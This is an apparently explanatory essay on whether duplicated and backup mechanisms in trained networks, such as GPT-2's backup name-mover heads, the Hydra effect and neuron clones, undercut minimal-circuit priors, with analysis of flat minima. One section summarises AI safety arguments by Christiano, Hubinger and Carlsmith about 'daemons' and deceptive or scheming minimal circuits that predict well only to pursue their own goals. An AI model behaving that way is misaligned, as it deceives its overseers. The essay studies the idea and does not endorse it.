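# Redundancy, flat minima and parameter degeneracy as a challenge to minimal-circuit priors

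## What a minimal-circuit prior says, and how duplicated mechanisms challenge it

A minimal-circuit prior compares solutions to the same problem and gives less weight to those that need more gates or components. Some researchers in machine learning and AI safety suspect that neural network training roughly follows such a prior, and that this helps explain why very large networks predict well on new data. But researchers who study the internals of trained networks often find more than one mechanism that can do the same job. The spare mechanisms should not be there if training penalized every component. How strongly they challenge the prior depends on what it counts, and the literature tends to mix at least three possible measures.

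### Training, circuits and priors

A neural network is a function made of layers of many small arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a score that is low when the network's outputs match the training data. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates each step from a small random batch of the data.

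"Circuit" has two meanings here. In interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, a circuit (or mechanism) is a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation, such as a handful of neurons or of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) gives three criteria for such a circuit: it preserves the model's behaviour, the behaviour is localised in it, and it is minimal. In computer science, a circuit is an arrangement of logic gates without loops, and its size is the number of gates. The minimal-circuit prior uses the computer science meaning. A "minimal" circuit in the interpretability sense need not be the smallest one that does the job. Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, showed that a circuit can pass the standard tests for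 faithfulness, completeness and minimality even when a smaller circuit also passes them.

"Prior" comes from Bayes' rule, which says how to revise the probability of a hypothesis h after seeing data D:

P(h | D) ∝ P(D | h) × P(h)

The prior, P(h), is the weight given to a hypothesis h before seeing the data D, and the posterior, P(h | D), is its weight afterwards. When two hypotheses fit the data equally well, P(D | h) is the same for both, so the ratio of their posteriors equals the ratio of their priors.

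In a large network, enormous numbers of weight settings reach the same low loss on the training data. Some compute different functions on new inputs, and others compute the same function by different means. *Why AI works* notes that a vast number of programs produce any given output, yet learning methods tend to arrive at simple ones. Something in the learning procedure therefore selects among the solutions that fit the data.

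One candidate for the prior is the random distribution from which training draws its starting weights. Under this prior, the volume of weight space around a trained network can be read as the probability of drawing that network at random, which is how *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) interprets volume. However, gradient descent has to reach a solution by small steps that each lower the loss, rather than by sampling from that distribution. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* (2023) makes this point against the common view that training finds simple solutions because they fill large regions of weight space.

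The parity problem is the standard example of a task with a compact solution that gradient descent struggles to find. The label records whether an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset of the input are 1, and linear algebra finds the solution quickly. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a discussion between Lucius Bushnaq, Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob, Vaintrob concluded from cases like this that what SGD can find matters even more than the Bayesian prior does.

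The "effective prior" of a training procedure is its tendency to produce some networks rather than others that fit the data equally well. The procedure includes the architecture, the starting weights, the optimiser, any penalties on the weights and the length of training. An effective prior describes the results of training and isn't specified in advance, so the claim that it is circuit size is empirical, and inspecting trained networks can provide evidence against it.

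### Three priors, and what a copy costs under each

Joe Carlsmith, writing about arguments that training might produce scheming AI systems, complained that talk of "simplicity" is often vague about which notion is meant and how SGD would select for it. People conflate three notions in particular: the shortest program, the smallest circuit and the fastest program.

The shortest-program prior goes back to Ray Solomonoff in 1964. Take a universal computer and feed it random bits, by coin flips, as its program. A particular program p of length ℓ(p) bits turns up with probability 2^−ℓ(p), so the probability of an output x is the sum over every program that prints it:

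P(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p)

The shortest such program dominates the sum, up to a constant factor, and its length is the Kolmogorov complexity of x. This is a description length in the programming language of the chosen computer. It ignores running time, so a ten-line program that runs for a billion years counts as simple.

Wyeth and Sturtivant (2023), in *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory*, built the corresponding prior for circuits. Their circuits are made of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1 and can be combined to compute any Boolean function. To sample from the prior, one picks a size g with some probability (they had 2^−(g+1) in mind), then picks uniformly at random among the circuits with g gates. The weight of a function is the total weight of all the circuits that compute it. This avoids two drawbacks of Solomonoff's construction, whose complexity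 measure depends on the choice of universal computer and whose programs may never finish.

A function with a small circuit always has a fairly short description, because a list of the circuit's gates describes it. With g gates and m inputs, the list must identify two sources for each gate among at most g + m wires, which takes about 2g × log₂(g + m) bits in total. But a function with a short description doesn't always have a small circuit, because a short program may run for a long time, and a circuit without loops needs separate gates for every step.

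Speed priors penalise running time instead. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed Prior does this for computations on a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer. Evan Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) uses the term for a family of priors, including some that combine circuit size with circuit depth and others that combine running time with program length. Depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, and it measures running time when all the gates can work at once. On a machine that handles one gate at a time, running time is roughly the gate count, which is how size and speed come to look like the same thing.

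Suppose a computation contains a subroutine with s gates and depth d, and a designer wants k copies of it, with a rule such as a majority vote to combine their results. The dispute over duplication depends on the simple arithmetic that follows.

A program that already contains the subroutine can run k copies by adding a loop, which takes a fixed number of bits, and the number k, which takes about log₂ k bits (a little more if the code must mark where the number ends, and less if k has a shorter description, as 2^20 does). A circuit has no loops, so k copies of s gates each take k × s gates, plus the gates of the combining rule. The copies sit side by side, so the circuit's depth is the depth d of one copy plus the few layers of the combiner.

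| Prior | What it charges for | One copy (s = 1,000, d = 20) | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest program | bits of code | code for the subroutine | 3 more bits, plus a fixed cost for the loop |
| Smallest circuit | gates | 1,000 | 8,000, plus the combiner |
| Fastest program, in parallel | depth | 20 | 20, plus the combiner |
| Fastest program, one gate at a time | steps | 1,000 | 8,000, plus the combiner |

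The gap is even wider in probabilities than in gate counts. Take ten input bits and compare a circuit of 100 gates with a doubled version of 200, ignoring the small combiner. Under the size distribution 2^−(g+1), the larger size is 2^100 times less likely. The probability of each size is also divided among all circuits of that size, and Wyeth and Sturtivant's upper and lower bounds on the number of circuits imply at least 2^163 times as many with 200 gates as with 100. The doubled circuit therefore has at least 2^263 times less weight than the single one. Under the shortest-program prior, the same doubling adds only one bit and a loop to the program.

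Real networks fall between these cases. Many architectures reuse weights. An image network, for example, may apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, so a description of the network includes them once even though the computation uses them at every position. Two attention heads that do the same job, however, each have their own weights. A code that lists every weight includes both sets in full, while a code that can describe the second head as a corrected copy of the first adds only the corrections. A description length is therefore hard to interpret unless the code is specified.

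### Who uses circuit size, and for what

The idea entered AI safety as a thought experiment. In *Open question* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon". A daemon is an algorithm that a search selects because it predicts well, but which predicts well only as a means to its own goals and may stop once conditions change. Christiano was fairly convinced that Solomonoff's prior has this problem, because a short program can use any amount of computation, including enough to simulate a scheming agent. Selecting for efficiency looked safer, because if a daemon concludes by reasoning that it should predict well, a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and just predict. Christiano did not offer this as a model of real training, and noted that nearly all realistic learning procedures also contain a strong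 simplicity prior, such as weight sharing.

Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) argued that the answer is yes for some tasks. It considers a family of tasks for which the smallest circuit searches for a good policy and then runs it. If the search finds a deceptive policy on one of those tasks, then the smallest circuit for a single task combining the whole family also behaves deceptively. The post frames the question as one about the fastest program and then treats "fastest" as "smallest circuit". When a commenter brought up giant lookup tables, which are very fast, Hubinger replied that a minimal circuit has to be small in width as well as depth, which rules them out. The distinction matters for duplicated mechanisms, because k copies take up k times the circuit size but add almost no running time if they run in parallel.

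Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) weighs such priors against evidence from double descent. In double descent, test error falls as models grow, rises to a peak at about the size where the model can only just fit its training data, and then falls again. Choosing the smallest model that fits would therefore land on the peak. One commenter objected that these experiments vary the network's width but not its depth, so they are weak evidence about parallel speed. Double descent is evidence against choosing small models to get good predictions, but it is weaker evidence about the effective prior, because a large network can hold a small circuit and leave the rest of its capacity unused.

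Wyeth and Sturtivant come closest to making the empirical claim. They believe that deep learning is a search over the space of circuits, and they call for experiments to test whether deep learning samples Boolean functions approximately according to the circuit prior.

Bushnaq and Hänni disagreed about whether circuits are the right comparison for neural networks. In the talk that started their discussion, Bushnaq treated weight settings as programs and argued that simple functions correspond to exponentially more settings than complicated ones, so fitting a large network to data approximates Solomonoff's method using little compute. Hänni preferred to compare networks with Boolean circuits, because networks are "already circuity things" and a function with a small program may have no small circuit. Hänni also said that nobody had shown that a uniform prior over circuits up to some size behaves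 like a prior that favours small ones, or how to get from a uniform prior over circuits to the weights of an actual network.

Bushnaq's later *Proof idea* (2025) suggests that the relevant complexity is closer to circuit size in a plain feed-forward network, where information passes through the layers once, and closer to program length in a recurrent network or in a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) that feeds its own output back in. But a follow-up, *From SLT to AIT* (2025), says that the ability to imitate a general-purpose computer may not be enough to make a network's prior resemble a prior over programs.

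This division matters for duplication. A transformer that writes text one word at a time runs the same weights at every step, so it can repeat a subroutine across steps without a second copy, as a program can. Within a single pass it cannot loop, so running a subroutine twice takes a second set of heads or neurons. If two heads do the same job in one pass, both count fully toward circuit size.

### The argument from duplication

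Put as an argument, the challenge has four steps:

1. Under a minimal-circuit prior, the smaller of two solutions that fit the data equally well has more weight.
2. A solution with a duplicated mechanism is larger than the same solution without the duplicate.
3. Trained networks contain duplicated mechanisms that do not improve the fit.
4. So the effective prior of training is not circuit size.

Step 3 is the empirical step. Its best-known support comes from backup heads, which are attention heads in language models that take over part of another head's function when an experimenter removes that head.

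One objection to step 1 is that a prior assigns weights to solutions rather than picking the smallest, so larger solutions can together outweigh smaller ones if there are enough of them. In the ten-input example, any single circuit of 100 gates has a weight below 2^−674, while all the circuits of 200 gates have a combined weight of 2^−201. If even a tiny share of the 200-gate circuits fit the data, a typical draw may well be larger than the smallest solution.

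Step 2 assumes that a copy takes up extra room, but the designer fixes the number of units before training, so a copy may occupy capacity that would otherwise sit idle. Leaving a neuron unused still constrains its weights somewhat. As Bushnaq explained in the comments on *From SLT to AIT*, they can take many values but not all, since large enough weights would switch the neuron on.

As for step 3, the copy may improve the fit after all. Hänni relayed a picture that Vaintrob thought plausible for networks trained on group operations (a family of algebra problems that includes clock arithmetic), in which the network adds up the outputs of many small circuits. Each circuit is only somewhat better than chance, but the sum is reliable because the errors cancel. Removing one circuit has little effect, which looks like duplication, but the network fails if most of them are removed.

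Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion applies only to priors on circuit size. Making k copies of a mechanism adds about log₂ k bits under a shortest-program prior and almost no penalty under a prior on parallel time, so a few redundant attention heads are compatible with both. Anyone who uses duplication to argue against simplicity in general has to show that the particular notion of simplicity in question heavily penalizes copies.

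Others read the same duplicated mechanisms as evidence for a rival thesis, that the effective prior is robustness. On this view, among networks that fit the data equally well, training favours those whose outputs change least under some disturbance. That disturbance could be a small shift in the weights, the loss of a component, or an error during the computation. The thesis has to specify which one it means, because a network that is robust to one may not be robust to the others.

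The theoretical support comes mainly from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's account of Bayesian learning for models in which different weights can give the same function. Daniel Murfet's *Simple versus Short* uses it to argue that the simplicity bias in Bayesian statistics goes beyond a bias towards short descriptions and, in one particular setting, includes a bias towards run-time error correction, the ability to give the right output even when some steps are misread. Murfet repeated the point to Bushnaq in the comments on *Proof idea*, saying that with error correction the theory's measure of complexity can be lower than the number of bits a solution uses. If that carried over to ordinary networks, a larger solution with built-in spares could be favoured over a smaller one without them, the reverse of step 1. However, the result applies to an ideal Bayesian learner, which SGD is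 not.

An alternative to the robustness thesis is that training barely penalizes copies and they arise by accident. Counting copies cannot distinguish these explanations, but varying the disturbance during training and checking whether the number of copies changes with it could.

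## Duplicated and backup mechanisms found in trained networks

The argument from duplication holds only if trained networks contain spare mechanisms that do not improve the fit. Researchers have often reported "redundancy", but the word covers at least four different things, not all of which support the argument.

Exact clones are units with the same output on every input. If two neurons both output h, and the next layer multiplies them by a and b, the sum ah + bh equals (a + b)h, so one neuron with outgoing weight a + b could replace both without changing the loss. Parallel mechanisms each contribute to the answer in the intact network, as in Hänni's picture of many small circuits whose errors cancel. A dormant backup contributes little or nothing until another component fails. Information may also be spread across many units, so that any large enough subset carries all of it even though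 no two units match.

| Kind of duplication | Measurement that identifies it |
|---|---|
| Exact clones | Compare the units' weights or outputs, then merge them and check that the function stays the same |
| Parallel mechanisms | Measure what each contributes in the intact network, then remove them singly and together |
| Dormant backup | Compare its contribution before and after removing the main mechanism |
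| Spread-out information | Keep random subsets of units and find the size at which performance holds up |

An exact clone or a fully dormant backup leaves the loss unchanged, as the argument requires. But parallel mechanisms and spread-out information may lower the loss by averaging out errors. If they do, the larger network fits better, and a minimal-circuit prior can accommodate it.

### Backup heads in the name-completion circuit

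The best-known backup mechanisms are in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes one type of sentence. A typical example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score called a logit, which it converts into a probability. The margin, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the other name, averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

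Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others turn attention away from the repeated name, and three "name-mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The circuit already contains parallel mechanisms, since all three name movers copy the same name and two kinds of head detect the repetition by different routes.

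Wang and colleagues found dormant backups when they removed the name movers. They used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is correct but keeps information about grammar. Setting the output to zero gave noisier results, perhaps because later components rely on its average value. With the name movers gone, other heads that normally did little on this task copied the name instead. Wang and colleagues listed eight of these heads, which they called backup name movers.

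The backups only partly explain why the model copes so well. GPT-2 small also has "negative" heads, which lower the logit of the correct name. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out what one of them, head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), does on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". This copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect and reduces the model's loss.

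Copy suppression can produce self-repair even when no other component takes over the removed component's job. Suppose a name mover adds 1.0 to a logit and a negative head responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. If an experimenter removes the name mover, the negative head has nothing to suppress and stops subtracting. The logit then falls by only 0.3 instead of 1.0, which looks like 0.7 of repair.

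To measure this effect, McDougall and colleagues removed name movers and compared every later head's contribution to the margin before and after. The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the total recovery. The backup heads instead attend less to a name when a name mover is copying it, and more when the name mover is gone. So 39% of the self-repair in the standard example of duplication isn't duplication, and at least one of the heads responsible for it lowers the loss in the intact model.

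### Self-repair on ordinary text

The name task is narrow, and its sentences follow a few templates. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same behaviour on general text. They removed single heads from Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, over a million tokens of its own training data. Each time, they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, a method called resample ablation. They defined

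self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, meaning what the head itself adds to that logit. If a head adds 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads showed self-repair, especially in later layers, and so did heads in other model families. But the repair was incomplete, because removing a head still lowered the logit on average. It was also erratic, whereas dedicated backups would presumably be more reliable. For the same head, the recovery on individual tokens ranged from almost nothing to more than the original effect, so removing the head sometimes improved the prediction.

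Some of the recovery doesn't come from heads or neurons at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, layer normalisation divides its activations by a factor S, proportional to their overall size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the factor drops to S′ and everything that remains is scaled up. If nothing else changes, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the correct token's logit was 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so the 2% rescaling offsets 38% of the drop.

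Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They also describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity, and they caution that the figure is rough. Some of the recovery also came from neurons that had partly cancelled the head's output and cancelled less of it once the head was removed, much as the negative heads do.

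These results led Rushing and Nanda to warn that ablation can put a network into internal states that no input would produce. The network was not trained on such states, so some apparent repair may be a meaningless side effect. That would seriously weaken the argument from duplication, since a response that occurs only under ablation is poor evidence of a spare mechanism.

This objection is weaker for the backup name movers, because Rushing and Nanda also saw them moving names on general text. They suggested that an earlier component signals that a name needs copying, and that the first head able to copy it does so and cancels the signal. If that head is missing, the signal persists and a later head responds to it. In support of this, the backup heads began to copy names when given the activations that the name movers normally read. Anecdotally, though, the model didn't seem to compensate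 for the loss of heads that attend to the previous token or continue repeated sequences.

The name-mover backups are a weaker challenge to the minimal-circuit prior if they exist because they are useful for something else. A head that copies names in other contexts may lower the loss there, and its overlap with the name movers on one kind of sentence would then add no gates for the prior to penalize. A backup would count against the prior only if it were unnecessary across the whole training distribution, and nobody has shown this for the name-mover backups.

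### The Hydra effect and the role of dropout

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units at each step and so favours networks that still work without them. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without any dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that required recalling a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, and removed whole attention layers one at a time.

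In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which had been lowering the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less after the removal. For layers in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Of the two responses, only the Hydra effect, in which other attention layers take over, looks like duplication. Compensation tracked the damage most closely at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. But at that layer, almost all of the compensation came from reduced suppression by neurons, and very little came from the Hydra effect.

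McGrath and colleagues found that self-repair can arise without dropout. Rushing and Nanda's results support this for single heads, since the Pythia models also had no dropout. McGrath and colleagues wrote that their result disproves the dropout hypothesis, but it doesn't rule out that dropout contributed to self-repair in GPT-2, which was trained with dropout.

The Hydra effect is harder to explain if it can arise without dropout. McGrath and colleagues pointed out that it protects against damage that never occurs when the model is in use, and so seems to waste parameters. They conjectured that gradient descent sometimes breaks components during training, which would favour networks that can tolerate the damage. This is a version of the robustness thesis, but they had no direct evidence for it.

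Repair could also be a by-product of something layers do all the time. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what adjacent layers add to a model's activations, without ablating anything. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 on a scale from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions).

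This behavior develops during training. Checkpoints of the language model OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it 5% of the way through training. It had begun to appear by 21%, then strengthened and spread to more layers. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled the strength of a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they deleted the output, the next layer in many cases began to add content in the same direction, as though replacing it. They cautioned that deletion creates states that never occur in training, and that this compensation may have a separate cause.

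At least some apparent repair may be an ordinary correction mechanism operating outside its normal range. But this mechanism can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2, one of the two model families that lack it. The checkpoints therefore show when correction between layers grows, but not when backup heads form.

### Finding backups that single ablations miss

A search that removes one component at a time will miss a perfectly dormant backup. Suppose one head supplies a signal that the answer depends on, and a backup head supplies it only when it is missing. Removing only the backup has no effect, so the search can't distinguish it from a head unrelated to the task unless the main head is also removed.

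Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, built a method around this difference. They first remove each candidate head from the intact model and measure how much the output changes. Then they remove a chosen set of primary heads, remove each candidate on top of that, and measure the further change. A candidate's score is the growth in its effect:

score = E(effect with the primary heads gone) − E(effect with the primary heads present)

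Here E is the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its original probability. Subtracting the effect in the intact model stops heads that are always important from looking like backups.

They tested the method on GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as the primary set and the other 141 heads as candidates. They measured how well the scores picked out the eight known backups using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup scores higher than a randomly chosen other candidate. Guessing gives 0.5. Removing heads one at a time from the intact model gave 0.603, and the best standard method that uses only the intact model gave 0.665. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, and the growth score gave 0.941. Even so, only four of the top eight heads were known backups.

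Wang and colleagues originally found the backups by removing name movers, so the test is somewhat circular. Gong and colleagues therefore used only the intact model to make a second list of five heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little. Three of the five were on the original list, and the growth score identified the five with an AUC of 0.983.

Several of their controls address the worry about artefacts:

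- When they held layer normalisation fixed, the AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983, and the backups kept about 80% of their growth. Rescaling therefore explains only a small part of the backups' response.
- Four ways of replacing a removed head's output gave AUCs between 0.941 and 0.974.
- They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removal. Using these as the primary set gave an average AUC of only 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers and not to damage in general.
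- They turned the name movers down gradually. Reducing their output by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% raised the size of the backups' output by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%.

The gradual test is perhaps the most persuasive, because the backups respond in proportion even to a 25% reduction, which is a much milder disturbance than deletion.

Gong and colleagues also added up the direct contributions of each group of heads to the margin, on sentences where the intact margin averaged 2.57:

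| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight known backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The heads' contributions do not add up exactly to the margin because other parts of the model also contribute. The known backup heads gained 1.11 and the other 133 heads gained 1.16, so the known backups supplied about 49% of the compensation from attention heads. Those 133 include the two negative heads, which is consistent with the 39% that McDougall and colleagues attributed to copy suppression.

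To check that the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the backups at their normal outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57, about half of the 1.11 that the backups had gained in direct contributions. The drop may have been smaller than that gain because other components compensated in turn.

In the intact model, head 10.6 attends strongly to the right name but adds only +0.07 to the margin. After the name movers are removed, it adds +0.21, while a randomly chosen comparison head adds +0.01. Head 10.6 is typical, since dividing the totals in the table by eight also gives +0.07 and +0.21.

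Calling the backups "dormant" is an exaggeration, because together the eight of them add 0.57 to the intact model's margin. For the choice between the two names alone, a margin of m gives a loss of ln(1 + e^−m). The loss is about 0.07 at the intact model's margin of 2.57, and would be about 0.13 at 2.00, the margin without the backups if nothing else compensated. So the backups probably improve the fit slightly even on the sentences where they are supposed to be idle, which makes them partly parallel mechanisms.

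Backups are harder to identify outside this circuit. Across 12 tests covering four types of head, the growth score was positively correlated with a separate measure of repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. On eight models other than GPT-2, heads chosen by the method completed a known circuit better than random heads did, but they outperformed the model's next most relevant heads in only five.

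### Interchangeable groups of neurons in wide image networks

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, studied the last layer of neurons before the output in wide, trained image classifiers. They kept a random subset of these neurons, set the rest to zero and measured the error without retraining. They repeated this for 500 random subsets of each size.

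Above a certain size, a random subset of a layer's neurons, which Doimo and colleagues called a clone, could classify the training images almost perfectly by itself. The threshold was about 50 neurons for judging whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, 100 for CIFAR-10 (photographs in 10 classes) and 200 for CIFAR-100 (100 classes). The layers had 512, 512 and 1,024 neurons respectively, enough for about ten, five and five clones. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) gives the same thresholds and treats them as the minimum number of neurons needed to fit the training set.

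Doimo and colleagues showed that a linear formula could reconstruct the whole layer's activity almost perfectly from one subset, and that the small remaining errors behaved like independent noise. Despite the name, these clones are not exact copies of individual neurons. The information is spread out, and the subsets are interchangeable because each is large enough to capture nearly all of it. Exact copying does appear in theoretical results that Doimo and colleagues cite for networks with a single hidden layer, where the best solutions given unlimited data contain neurons that duplicate the key features.

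The extra neurons improve predictions on new images. Above the threshold, the test error approached that of a large ensemble of networks, and the remaining gap shrank in proportion to 1/√w, where w is the number of neurons kept. Quadrupling the neurons therefore halves the gap, just as quadrupling the number of independent measurements halves the error of their average.

Whether this supports the argument from duplication depends on what "fit" means. If it means accuracy on the training data, the other clones are surplus, because one clone is enough to classify almost all of that data correctly. Their benefit on new images doesn't answer the argument, since those images aren't used in training. Training, however, minimises a loss that can keep falling after every training image is classified correctly, for instance as the network becomes more confident, so extra clones might still lower it.

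The timing of the clones is slight evidence that training does not select for the smallest sufficient group of neurons. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, the subsets gradually became more independent of each other until about epoch 160 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when the full network stopped making mistakes on the training images. Over the next 20 epochs, random subsets of 128 and 256 neurons also reached zero training error. Training therefore kept making the subsets more self-sufficient after the full network had reached zero error, whereas selecting for the smallest sufficient group should have made them less so.

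However, the same network did not develop clones when trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The clones therefore depend on the training procedure, and they may exist because they reduce the penalty.

Clones were also absent from networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Even the widest of these networks, with 8,192 neurons in its last layer, misclassified about 8% of its training images. Clones therefore appeared only in networks that had spare capacity after fitting their data. This pattern would arise if training barely penalises copies and lets them fill unused capacity, but it would also arise from a preference for robustness among networks that fit equally well.

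## Whether extra copies make the loss landscape flatter

According to the robustness thesis, training keeps copies because they protect the network from some disturbance. The easiest disturbance to analyse is a small shift in the weights. A minimum of the loss is flat if such a shift away from it raises the loss only a little. If copies flatten minima, a preference for flat minima could explain why trained networks contain copies. But copies flatten minima only under some measures of flatness, and a backup that is inactive until a whole component fails need not flatten them at all.

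### Measures of flatness

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the effect of a small shift δ in the weights w depends on the second derivatives:

loss(w + δ) ≈ loss(w) + ½ δᵀHδ

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. A shift of length r in the weights raises the loss by at most about ½r² times the largest eigenvalue. Independent random noise of variance σ² on every weight raises the loss on average by about ½σ² times the trace, the sum of the eigenvalues. One can also measure the average loss under noise directly, which still works when the shifts are too large for these approximations to hold.

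For squared error, once the network fits its training data perfectly, the trace equals the squared gradient of the outputs with respect to the weights, averaged over the training examples. So a flat network is one whose outputs barely change when its weights change. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown, 2023) starts from this result.

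These quantities take a lot of compute to measure in large models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) describes measuring the largest eigenvalue directly as prohibitive for large language models, and instead uses a less compute-intensive measure on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Most evidence about flatness therefore comes from small networks, whereas the best-known backup heads are in language models.

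The classic argument for preferring flat minima comes from Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Flat Minima* (1997). They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant, and argued that such a minimum has a short description. The description lists every weight, but only to the precision the network needs. A weight between −1 and 1 takes about 10 bits if it must be correct to within 0.001, but only about 3 bits if an error of 0.1 is harmless. A network that takes fewer bits to describe is simpler, so it should be less likely to overfit (learn accidents of its training data).

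*Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) points out that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also required the minimum to be equally flat for each parameter, so flatness in a few directions is not enough for this argument.

### Parallel paths in a linear network

A very small network is enough to show what copying does to these measures. It has one input and one output, joined by k parallel paths. Each path multiplies its input by L weights in turn, and the output is the sum over the paths. The network therefore multiplies its input by a slope

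s = Σ (product of the L weights on a path)

Let the target slope be 1 and the loss be ½(s − 1)². Each of the k paths supplies 1/k of the slope, and its weights are balanced, so every weight equals k^(−1/L).

The derivative of the slope with respect to one weight is the product of the other weights on its path, which is (1/k) ÷ k^(−1/L) = k^(1/L − 1). Because the error s − 1 is zero at the minimum, each entry of the Hessian is just the product of two such derivatives. The Hessian then has a single non-zero eigenvalue, equal to its trace, which is the sum of kL squared derivatives:

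trace = kL × k^(2/L − 2) = L × k^(2/L − 1)

The squared weight norm, the sum of all the squared weights, is

norm² = kL × k^(−2/L) = L × k^(1 − 2/L)

For a single path, this agrees with Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020), in *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks*, who also proved that balanced weights give the flattest minimum. (Their trace is twice as large because their loss has no factor of ½.)

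| Depth L | Trace, 1 path | Trace, 8 paths | Norm², 1 path | Norm², 8 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.41 | 4 | 11.3 |

At depth 1, copying makes the minimum sharper. At depth 2 it changes neither the trace nor the squared norm, and at depth 3 eight paths halve the trace but double the squared norm. The product of the two is always L², so in this network copies can flatten the minimum only by increasing the squared norm. Training that penalises large weights would therefore counteract the flattening.

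The result also depends on the size of the noise. At depth 3, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every weight gives an average loss of 0.0152 with one path and 0.0078 with eight, close to the values predicted from the traces. But the eight-path network has smaller weights (0.5 instead of 1), so the same noise is larger relative to them. Once the standard deviation exceeds about 0.54, the average loss is higher with eight paths than with one.

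Now suppose instead that the noise on each weight is proportional to the weight, with standard deviation σ times its size. Each path's output then has variance ((1 + σ²)^L − 1)/k², and adding k independent paths gives

output variance = ((1 + σ²)^L − 1)/k

This falls as 1/k at every depth only if the errors on the paths are independent. If every weight instead grows by 1%, the slope becomes 1.01^L however many copies there are.

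Copying flattens the minimum under proportional noise at any depth, but under small noise of fixed size only at depth 3 or more. It does not flatten the minimum under a shift that affects all the copies alike. Anyone who claims that training keeps copies because they make the minimum flatter needs to specify which kind of noise training resists.

Exact clones of a neuron add a different kind of flatness. Only the sum of two clones' outgoing weights matters, so one weight can grow as the other shrinks by the same amount without changing the loss. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) studies these lines of equal loss. The curvature along such a line is zero, but the other directions need not be flat. Cloning a neuron usually turns a minimum into a line of saddle points, from which the loss can fall in some direction.

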